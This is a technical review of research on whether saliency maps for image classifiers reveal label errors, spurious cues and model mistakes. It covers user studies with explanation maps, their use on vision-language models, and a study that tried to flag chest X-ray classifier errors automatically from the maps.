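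$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(t \mid x)$$

One network was trained to name a handwritten digit, and another to detect whether half of the digit had been deleted. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for the first network as for an untrained one, but the second network's map was clearly different from the untrained network's.

They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, in this case the espresso. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso, while maps from an untrained network marked both pictures.

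The reply shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, but not that it can separate two classes within one network, which a pair of maps requires. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, mostly by looking at examples. They also conclude that the sanity checks may be too easy to pass, which weakens both the case for Grad-CAM and the case against its rivals.

### Training labels flipped on purpose

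In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a wrong label leaves a visible trace in a map, using a network that classified images as birds or dogs. They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. The resulting network was 88% accurate on test images, compared with 94% for one trained on clean labels.

They then took a mislabelled training image and drew its map twice, once from the network that had learned the wrong label and once from a network that had learned the right one. The two maps looked alike for all 15 methods tested, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The SSIM between a map and random noise is close to zero. The methods included plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

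The same team also planted a false cue by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the cue so well that it classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present. This time the maps showed the fault by marking the background. When the team compared them with the pattern expected from a network that relied on the background, SSIM ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. When the team compared them with a simpler standard that put all the importance on the background and none on the animal, most methods scored between 0.4 and 0.7, but two scored below 0.1.

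The standard is open to question. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it did well when shown only the animals or only the backgrounds. A map that also marks the bird may therefore be accurate. The earlier experiment shows that maps can reveal a large, visible cue, but it is a less reliable measure of how accurately they do so.

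In the same project, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. Adebayo and colleagues report these median ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
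| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a background cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained with wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions. They also relied on predictions when the network's top layer had random weights and when it was shown breeds it had never been trained on. For the network with the background cue, most said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, but noticing this did not reliably lead them to the right decision. Their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the network.

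People can often recognise dog breeds, so they could see that a prediction was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on maps for a task they know nothing about. But on such a task, people would also find it harder to tell whether the map was reasonable.

These results concern wrong training labels, but a classifier's errors are usually counted against the labels of test images. A training label can alter the network and therefore every map it produces, whereas a test label plays no part in training. Changing a test photograph's label from "pier" to "suspension bridge" leaves the maps for both classes exactly the same and can only affect which maps the analyst chooses to draw.

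The SSIM figures compare two networks, whereas a pair of maps compares two classes within one network, so the figures do not measure how similar a pair will be for a mislabelled test image. The warning against looking for a typical "wrong label" appearance still applies.

Randomly flipped labels also differ from ImageNet's systematic mistakes. One flipped label among thousands of correct ones has little influence on what a network learns, but many tigers labelled "tiger cat" could teach it to make the same mistake. That would affect its maps in ways that this experiment did not test. Adebayo and colleagues think ranking training images by their influence on a prediction is a more promising way to find mislabelled ones.

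### Evidence that is missing from the picture

A model can choose a class because something is missing from the image. In some of the mix-ups between beagles and basset hounds described earlier, the dog's legs were outside the picture, so a heatmap could not highlight them.

Zhou and colleagues measured a version of this problem with pictures of birds. They took two species at a time and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered only the pictures in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a colour shift. A network could beat guessing only by detecting whether a picture had been altered. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate.

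Since the researchers knew which region $F$ mattered, they could calculate how much of each map's total importance fell there:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the value the map gives to pixel $i$. The result should be close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map with random values would have scored about 40%.

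The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network responds to the watermark and outputs the other class by default when it detects none. Methods such as LIME are also at a disadvantage because it is easier to hide an existing watermark than to create a missing one. A map for the default class may then highlight part of the bird, wrongly implying that the network used it.

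An analyst can also make the opposite error and reject an accurate map. Suppose that pictures of one class have a watermark at the top and pictures of the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the empty strip at the top, so a map that highlights this strip is right. An analyst who sees nothing there might dismiss the highlight as noise.

SHAP's maps did not always match the theory behind them either. If each original label is kept with probability $r$ and the network is perfect, the alteration should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the Shapley value. Keeping 60% of the labels, for example, gives a minimum of 90%. As $r$ rose, the alteration's share in SHAP's maps fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

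Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before investigating the real network, the analyst train another that must use a known feature and check whether the chosen method finds it. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on missing legs could train another that must rely on them and see what its maps look like.

Choosing a better method may also help. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained networks to give a fixed answer whenever a picture contained a small trigger, and saved copies of each network as it learned. A faithful map should mark the trigger more as the network comes to depend on it. In one example, the correlation between how much the map marked the trigger and how much the network depended on it was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME.

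Zhou and colleagues had looked for a similar trend during training and found it consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. This may be partly because a compact trigger is probably easier to highlight than a blur or colour shift. He and colleagues also report that methods chosen using their tests were better at detecting planted shortcuts. They warn that some researchers choose settings that make maps easier to read without considering whether the maps remain faithful.

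Their work also exposes a weakness in deletion tests. In one example, they tested two explanation methods on a network that looked for security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that either method ranked highest lowered the network's score by about 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A large drop is therefore little evidence that a method has found the important words unless it is compared with the drop from random deletion.

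### A better map without a better model

When a map marks the wrong place, that place may not be the cause of the error. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially assumed that it was, and expected that training a network to use the right part of an X-ray would improve both its maps and its accuracy on new data.

Researchers built training sets that contained a misleading cue to the diagnosis. In one, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital dataset, while the test set reversed the pattern. In another, the cue for pneumonia was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A network that learned to recognise the hospital or the direction would do badly on the test.

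The team tried several ways to steer the network towards a chosen region. Masked training scrambled the pixels outside that region. ActDiff penalised the network if its internal summary changed when those pixels were scrambled, and GradMask penalised large gradients outside the region. For the heart, the region excluded the edges of the picture, and for pneumonia it consisted of boxes around the signs of disease.

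The table gives some of their results. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Overlap compares the chosen region with the most strongly marked pixels, taking as many as the region contains, and a perfect match would give 1.

| Test | Training method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, with trap | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 |
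| | Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Pneumonia, with trap | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Enlarged heart, no trap | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| | GradMask | 0.94 | 0.55 |

On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, but the maps remained poor, while GradMask gave the best overlap but left the network's predictions at about chance. With no trap, GradMask improved the heart maps and barely affected accuracy.

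The relationship was much stronger in an artificial task where networks counted crosses and a small box in a corner revealed the answer. In that task, methods that moved the maps away from the box also improved accuracy. The assumption therefore works when the misleading cue occupies a separate part of the image. Hospital equipment, however, can affect contrast or texture everywhere, including inside the heart, so a map that highlights the heart is weak evidence that the network is ignoring those effects.

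Viviano and colleagues note that their samples were small, their training and test data differed greatly, and other settings might show a closer relationship. Even so, someone who repairs a network after an error should judge the repair by its accuracy on new images.

### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

The planted backgrounds in the 2020 study were conspicuous, and the researchers knew about them. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the analyst does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class as a cue.

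To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class with the cue, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

The maps could reveal a visible cue when the researchers mapped images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the faulty network's maps were too similar to the normal network's to expose the fault reliably. The maps also suggested that a normal network depended on a tag it did not use.

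Both results matter for counted errors. If a misclassified image does not contain the shortcut, the pair of maps gives an analyst little warning of it. In another image, a bright tag may suggest a shortcut that does not exist. Adding the tag to other images and measuring how often the answer changes would settle whether the shortcut is real, as it did in the study.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group about possible false cues and left the other uninformed. Participants saw a SmoothGrad map, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the faulty networks. In the informed group, only a method that measures a network's dependence on a named concept helped, and it worked only for visible cues.

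Maps are therefore more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for discovering an unknown fault. The researchers advise making maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue belongs to. When a prediction is counted as an error, that class may be neither the image's recorded label nor the class the model predicted.

### Class names that overlap in vision-language models

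Models such as CLIP compare an image with written class names, so users can easily request a map for anything. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that maps for these models often highlight objects that do not match the name. For example, the map for "cat" may highlight a dog. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, several methods also highlighted an animal when the requested class was "sheep".

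They trace this to the text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the names. Related names point in similar directions. If class $A$ is in the picture and class $B$ is not, and if the mapping method is linear in the text embedding, then

$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B \perp A}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the maps, $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two embeddings, and $V_{B \perp A}$ is the map for the part of $B$ that has nothing in common with $A$. With a cosine of 0.6, the map for the absent class contains 60% of the map for the present one. The remaining term can strengthen this false signal or cancel it, so the equation alone does not show that the finished map will be wrong.

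Such overlap is normal. Across all pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, the average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. The highest was 1.00, so at least two classes have practically the same embedding, and their maps would be practically the same for any given picture.

To reduce the problem, Bilgiç and colleagues subtract the directions of related concepts from that of the requested name before drawing the map. With a single related concept, this leaves $V_B - \cos(\theta_{AB})V_A$, which resembles the difference maps described earlier except that one map is scaled down first. For each class, they started from a list of 40 concepts written by a language model and excluded any that were too close to the class itself.

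The method was tested on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, a score for telling present classes from absent ones rose from 65.4 to 71.8, where 50 is chance. Most of the gain came from better maps for present classes. The overlap between the object and the map for an absent class barely changed, from 33.8 to 34.2. An analyst using the corrected maps would still see real objects highlighted for classes that are absent from the photograph.

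This makes a pair of maps from such a model especially easy to misread. If the model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", the map for "wolf" may cover the dog simply because the two names are related. A map for "sheep" on the same photograph would show how much highlighting appears for an animal that isn't there.

### Choosing, knowing and excusing

Some errors come from the person reading the maps, who may choose the most striking cases. If one in a thousand of VGG-16's roughly 15,000 counted errors gave a striking pair of maps by chance, there would still be about 15 candidates for a figure with four pictures.

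An analyst who keeps only the clearest pairs of maps may also wrongly conclude that most errors are due to ambiguous labels. Pairs are easiest to understand when each map marks a separate object, and such photographs often have several valid labels. Sampling the errors at random and including the unclear pairs avoids this bias.

A map can also mislead when the reader knows both class names before looking at it. A reader who sees the caption "syringe" searches the bright region for something long and thin, so the map seems much clearer than it would without the caption. Crowd workers in the Grad-CAM study, who had no such caption, often misidentified the class. The uninformed participants in the 2022 study were at a similar disadvantage compared with the researchers, who had planted the cue.

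One precaution is to hide the class names and shuffle the two maps. The reader describes what each map marks and guesses its class before seeing the names. If the guesses are no better than chance over a set of errors, the maps added little to what the reader could infer from the names. Someone else should judge the labels from the photographs alone, so that a persuasive map cannot influence the verdict.

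A map that makes a mistake understandable can also make it seem excusable. Selvaraju and colleagues came close to this view when they called VGG-16's errors justifiable in light of the maps. But a good explanation can just as easily count against a model, as in the doctor and nurse example, where it showed that the network needed fixing.

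## Whether maps help people and monitoring systems find errors

Many researchers have measured how well people perform a task after being given explanation maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of these user studies. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. One study can report all three under different conditions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large or consistent the effects were.

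The task made more difference. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the model, for example by predicting its answer or noticing a bias, than when they had to classify the image themselves. Reviewing a counted error involves both tasks, because people have to classify the image to decide whether the label is right and judge the model to find out why its answer differed from the label.

### Guessing the classifier's wrong answer

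In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) ran two experiments with 150 crowd workers. Each worker saw a photograph that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, along with its recorded class, and had to guess which of five classes the classifier had predicted. The other four were random ImageNet classes, so picking at random would give an accuracy of 0.20.

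Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation, which looks for the 20%, 40% or 50% of the image that best preserves the model's answer. If the maps explained the error, workers who saw them should have guessed the model's wrong answer more often.

The researchers also inspected 1,000 misclassified images and sorted them into five types of error:

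- **Part of an object.** The model responded to one part, such as a restaurant's dome that looked like the canopy of a rickshaw.
- **Another object.** The model named something else in the picture.
- **Similar appearance.** The model confused the object with a class that looks like it.
- **Learned context.** The model relied on the setting, as when it answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one.
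- **Label error.** The recorded class was wrong.

The table gives the workers' accuracy, with the number of images in brackets.

| Type of error | Experiment 1, maps | Experiment 1, no maps | Experiment 2, maps | Experiment 2, no maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an object | 0.77 (29) | 0.76 (25) | 0.57 (44) | 0.52 (44) |
| Another object | 0.83 (23) | 0.77 (10) | 0.74 (20) | 0.71 (20) |
| Similar appearance | 0.71 (28) | 0.87 (47) | 0.66 (112) | 0.84 (112) |
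| Learned context | 0.54 (15) | 0.75 (12) | 0.41 (18) | 0.59 (18) |
| Label error | 0.71 (5) | 0.78 (6) | 0.67 (6) | 0.77 (6) |
| All | 0.73 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.63 (200) | 0.73 (200) |

Maps lowered overall accuracy in both experiments. The loss was statistically significant for the similar-appearance and learned-context types, but not for the others. In the second experiment, the similar-appearance type accounted for about 95% of the net loss.

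The second experiment is stronger because both conditions used the same photographs and no worker took part in both. In the first, the conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The condition without maps also had more similar-appearance errors, which were the easiest to guess. With the same mix of errors as the other condition, its accuracy would have been about 0.79, which still leaves a gap of six percentage points.

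The random options limit what the result means. Suppose a classifier mistakes one kind of fox for another. If the other four options are random classes, a worker can pick the predicted fox without a map, so a map can only distract. The task would be much harder if all five options were foxes, and the maps might then have a different effect. Showing five maps at once may also have confused people or hidden the benefit of the best one.

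The results provide almost no evidence about label errors, because the second experiment had only six images with label errors per condition and five answers per image. Accuracies of 0.67 and 0.77 therefore correspond to 20 and 23 right answers out of 30.

Some label errors may also have been put in other categories. Shen and Huang classed only 17 of their 400 test images, about 4%, as label errors. Guo found wrong labels in 28% of ResNet-50's errors on the ImageNet validation set, and Shen and Huang's classifier was only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50. A ladybug mislabelled as a leaf beetle could easily be mistaken for a case where the classifier confused similar insects, so the similar-appearance group may well contain correct predictions.

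### Anticipating the model's answer

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict what a classifier would answer without telling them whether it was right. Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by simulating a learner and looking for the examples most likely to lead that learner to the model's answer.

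Applied to pixels, the same idea produces a map equivalent to that of RISE, the random-mask method mentioned earlier. The software hides parts of an image $x$ with 1,000 random masks $m_i$, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible). It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class $y$ probable:

$$\text{map} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,p(y \mid x, m_i)}{\sum_i p(y \mid x, m_i)}$$

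The analysis covered 631 participants, who each judged 150 photographs, 100 of which the model had misclassified. For those 100, participants chose between the recorded class and the predicted class, the two classes that paired maps would explain. However, they saw a map of the photograph for the predicted class only.

The table shows how often two groups correctly predicted the model's answer. One group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the class names, while the other group of 66 also saw maps and helpful example pictures.

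| | Class names only | With examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Model right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People tended to assume the model would classify images as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. The explanations weakened this assumption, but people still scored below the 50% expected from guessing when the model was wrong.

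The overall gain also depends on how many errors the test contained. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the rates in the table would give an overall score of about 80% without explanations and 75% with them.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect of maps across all 15 versions of the experiment. Maps multiplied participants' odds of predicting correctly by about 1.5 when the model was wrong and by about 0.57 when it was right. A 33% chance of anticipating an error would rise to about 43%, while an 85% chance of anticipating a correct answer would fall to about 76%.

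Both changes arose because the maps made participants more likely to expect a mistake, whether or not the model had made one. The odds of expecting a mistake rose by a factor of about 1.5 when the model was wrong and about 1.75 when it was right. The maps therefore did not make participants better at telling the model's mistakes from its correct answers.

The maps may have been less useful because they came from a standard ResNet-50, while participants were predicting the outputs of a version with a different final layer.

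*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that participants similarly overestimated a classifier. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Maps helped lay users predict its outcomes, but only with 60.7% accuracy. The paper also notes that maps helped very little when the classifier had missed something, because a map of what supports a class cannot show that evidence is absent.

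### Why the two results can both be true

In the study by Yang and colleagues, people could take a strange map as a sign that the model might be wrong. For example, when the model labelled a barn as a flagpole, the map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. Shen and Huang had already told their workers that the model was wrong, so such a sign was of no use to them. The workers had to identify which wrong class the model had chosen, and a highlighted region may fit several classes.

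Müller reconciles the studies in a similar way, arguing that maps can help people notice that a model may err, but do not help them understand why it confuses classes that look alike. Müller cites a project that asked people to predict a model's answers in three settings. Maps helped when the model had a bias, and when people had to learn how it told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help with two fox species that the model often confused, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

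This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Müller concludes that maps help people understand errors caused by misleading cues, yet Shen and Huang's workers did worse with maps on errors from learned context. This may be because the workers chose from random options. A worker who sees a bathroom can choose "shower curtain" from a list of otherwise unrelated classes without knowing which part of the image the model used. The context results also come from only 45 images, so they may not hold for a larger set.

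### Choosing among maps for several classes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing paired maps. They showed crowd workers four Grad-CAM maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and asked which map was for the correct class and which was for the class the model had predicted. They left out the class names so that people had to rely on the maps.

Each study had 50 participants. One set of pictures showed birds, which most participants would have found hard to identify, and the other came from ImageNet. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

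| Pictures | Correct class found, model right | Correct class found, model wrong | Predicted class found, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the model was wrong, people could hardly tell which map belonged to the correct class. They were better at finding the map for the predicted class, especially for birds. One would expect this from maps that reflect only the model's scores.

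The researchers also told participants the recorded class of the ImageNet pictures, which might have helped with crowded scenes. However, the share of participants who found the correct map on the model's errors fell slightly, from 30.0% to 27.2%.

A further test used BagNet, a network that adds up the values in each class's map and predicts the class with the largest total. To identify its prediction, people only had to choose which of four maps had the most red and least blue. They chose correctly for 30.0% of misclassified birds. If people cannot see which of four maps has the largest total, they are unlikely to judge from a pair of maps how close the recorded class came to being predicted.

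A single map also easily convinced people. When Kim and colleagues showed one prediction with its Grad-CAM map, participants believed 67% of the wrong predictions for birds and 55% of those for ImageNet.

These participants were not experts and, unlike them, an analyst with paired maps would know which class each map explained. Class names alone can help people identify the object, so an experiment that shows them needs a comparison group that sees the names but no maps.

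### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran an experiment with such a comparison group. They showed 320 lay people a picture, the predicted class and the model's confidence, and asked whether the prediction was correct. All participants saw a definition and three sample pictures of the predicted class before each question.

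Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of two kinds of explanation map, or the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the image by the network's measure. Another group saw a map from a program that marks prominent objects without using the classifier.

The classifier labelled a third of the images correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The remaining third had tiny alterations designed to make the classifier fail. The table shows the participants' accuracy on the full set of images and on a harder set containing only dogs.

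| What people saw besides the prediction | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and map of prominent objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Showing people similar pictures helped with general ImageNet classes, perhaps because they could see that the image did not belong with those pictures. It did not help with dogs, where an example of the wrong breed may look very much like the dog in the image.

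Maps did better when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The classifier's confidence alone could separate right from wrong predictions with 80.8% accuracy. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a map scored two to four points higher. However, the gain also appeared with the map of prominent objects, so it is weak evidence that people understood the classifier. The maps may instead have drawn their attention to the object or made them more willing to reject predictions.

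Nguyen and colleagues re-examined images of medium difficulty that people shown similar pictures had misjudged, and considered about 63% of the labels debatable. Because answers were scored against these labels, a participant who correctly accepted a second valid class would have been marked wrong.

### Ratings measure how persuasive a map is

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people two maps of a misclassified image, one for the recorded class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the maps justified the misclassification, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The network was a VGG-16 trained to recognise 20 kinds of animal. Each survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation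 methods.

The average ratings for nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38, just above the neutral answer of 3. Individual ratings varied far more, with standard deviations above 1 for every method, so the ranking of the methods means little.

A high rating would not show that a map was accurate either. Suppose the network called a pig a rhinoceros because of the mud in the background. A faithful map would mark the mud, and a participant might reasonably say that mud did not justify the answer. A misleading map that marked the pig's body could get a better rating because the two animals have a similar build. Participants could not check what the network had used, so they could only judge whether the maps gave a believable explanation.

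Another experiment by Samuel and colleagues shows how far ratings can differ from performance. They gave people maps for a network's four highest-scoring classes and asked which map belonged to the recorded class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Recorded class's map found | Average rating for justifying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 3.22 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | 3.36 |
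| Integrated gradients | 22.2% | 3.11 |

FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers, had the second-highest rating of the nine methods, but people could not use its maps to identify the recorded class. An analyst who relied on ratings would choose FullGrad over Grad-CAM, which performed much better on the practical task.

Researchers still use ratings to evaluate maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether the maps made them trust the classification. More trust is an improvement only when the classification is right. People in the *HIVE* study believed wrong bird predictions, and their trust would presumably have raised a map's score on such a scale.

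### Experts and people with technical training

Experts might gain more from maps because they know what the highlighted parts mean. Only about six of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested specialists on images from their own field, and about four tested experts in AI.

Maps usually did not make doctors more accurate. In one medical study, maps helped doctors when disease was present but also led them to see disease in healthy images. Interviews with AI developers were more encouraging. Developers used maps to form and test ideas about what a model relied on, although some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem.

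Nguyen and colleagues also repeated their accept-or-reject task with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time. Both groups were small and neither worked without explanations, so the results do not show whether Grad-CAM helped.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a study in which all the experts saw explanations based on named concepts. Accuracy was 81.7% for those who also saw maps and 75% for the others. The maps may have helped, but the study was too small to establish this ($p = 0.09$).

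*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people with machine learning experience could choose between a sound model and one trained on wrong labels. Both models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the faulty one had learned from pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples of the models' answers, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each new image.

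Without maps, participants were right 67.8% of the time. In the six conditions with maps, accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 80.0%, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even artificial maps designed to reveal the answer raised accuracy only to 75.6%. The margins of error were about nine or ten percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

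*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the human participant with a program. Its simulation of the label-error test in the 54-person debugging study was more than 95% accurate when given the model's predictions. According to the paper, the maps themselves showed no obvious sign of the wrong labels, which were on training images rather than test images, as in the original study.

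### Using maps to monitor a classifier

A hospital cannot have a person check every map, but software could measure each one and flag those that look unusual. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They evaluated each model on 303,768 decisions from three sites: the training hospital, Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi.

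A decision here is the model's answer about one finding, such as an enlarged heart, on one radiograph. The model flags the finding if its score for that finding is above a threshold. At the training hospital, about 64% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong according to the labels, so there were many errors for an alarm to detect.

The researchers reasoned that a map for a chest finding should concentrate on the chest. They measured this by anatomical enrichment:

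$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total value inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image covered by the chest region}}$$

If the chest covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the map's value, $E$ is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

They then measured how well enrichment separated correct decisions from wrong ones, using the area under the curve for failure detection. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, as with the AUC described earlier.

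The comparison measure was the decision margin, the distance between the model's score and the threshold. This differs from the margin between two classes described earlier because the model decides on each finding separately. The table gives the results for flagged findings at the training hospital.

| Model | Enrichment | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.484 | 0.646 |
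| Vision transformer | 0.524 | 0.660 |

The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest whether its flags were right or wrong. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which also tends to lie in the chest. Someone who accepted a flag because the map looked anatomically sensible would therefore accept many false alarms.

#### Adding the map to the model's confidence

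Enrichment might still help when combined with other signals. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the decision margin and the difference between the model's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted one version with enrichment and one without, using patients from the training hospital, and tested each on other patients and at the new sites.

Enrichment made almost no difference for flagged findings at the training hospital. At the new sites, the area under the curve changed by between −0.023 and +0.005. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

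The largest loss occurred with the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the training hospital, after accounting for the other signals, the network's more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany a wrong flag, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps more often accompanied correct flags (area under the curve 0.618), so the detector's rule was wrong there.

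Most of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and the classifier gets some wrong more often. If hospitals see these findings in different proportions, the overall relation between concentration and correctness can change even if it stays the same within each finding. Within individual findings, enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals.

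In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest decision margins reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Refitting the detector with labels from the new site looked promising for findings that the models had missed, raising the area under the curve by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and external site. The analysis was exploratory, and a hospital would need its own labelled cases to repeat it. Chapagai and colleagues think these cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds.

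#### Wrong labels in the monitoring test

Software extracted the training hospital's labels from radiology reports, and some of the labels are wrong. Some supposed false alarms were probably real findings missing from the labels. A map that marked real disease in such a case would count as evidence against the monitoring method.

Noisy labels cannot explain all the poor results, because panels of radiologists labelled the images from Stanford and Hanoi. Enrichment was no better than chance at Stanford for either model, and adding it to the detector did not help at either external site.

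Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarising a map. A measure of disagreement between several explanation methods, or a comparison of maps for two competing diagnoses, might perform differently. The researchers also did not ask radiologists to use the maps, so their results cover automatic alarms but not what a trained reader might notice.

### Sorting label errors from model errors

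The experiments are evidence against using maps to flag individual errors automatically, at least with the measure tested on chest radiographs. They are also evidence against relying on maps to explain errors to lay users, particularly when the two classes look alike.

These studies do not show whether experts could use paired maps to tell label errors from model errors. Kim and colleagues included the maps for both classes, but their participants were lay people who saw no class names. Samuel and colleagues showed both maps but asked only whether the maps seemed justified. Müller's review includes no task type in which people decide whether the label or the model is at fault. Levin and colleagues sorted some of ResNet-50's errors by cause but did not compare their judgements with those of people who had no maps.

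A direct test would start with predictions counted as errors, whose labels specialists had checked without seeing maps. Other experts would then decide whether each case was a label error, an ambiguous label or a genuine model error. One group would see the picture and both class names, and another would also see the paired maps. The test needs the group without maps because the names alone may be enough to judge the cases, as the panel review of ViT-3B's errors suggests.

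A third group could see maps that highlight prominent objects without using the classifier. If these maps helped just as much, the benefit would come from directing attention to parts of the picture rather than from explaining the model.

The test would need many more cases than the existing studies provide. It would need about 1,250 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, and more if several judgements came from the same expert or concerned the same image. Shen and Huang's second experiment had 30 answers about label errors in each condition.
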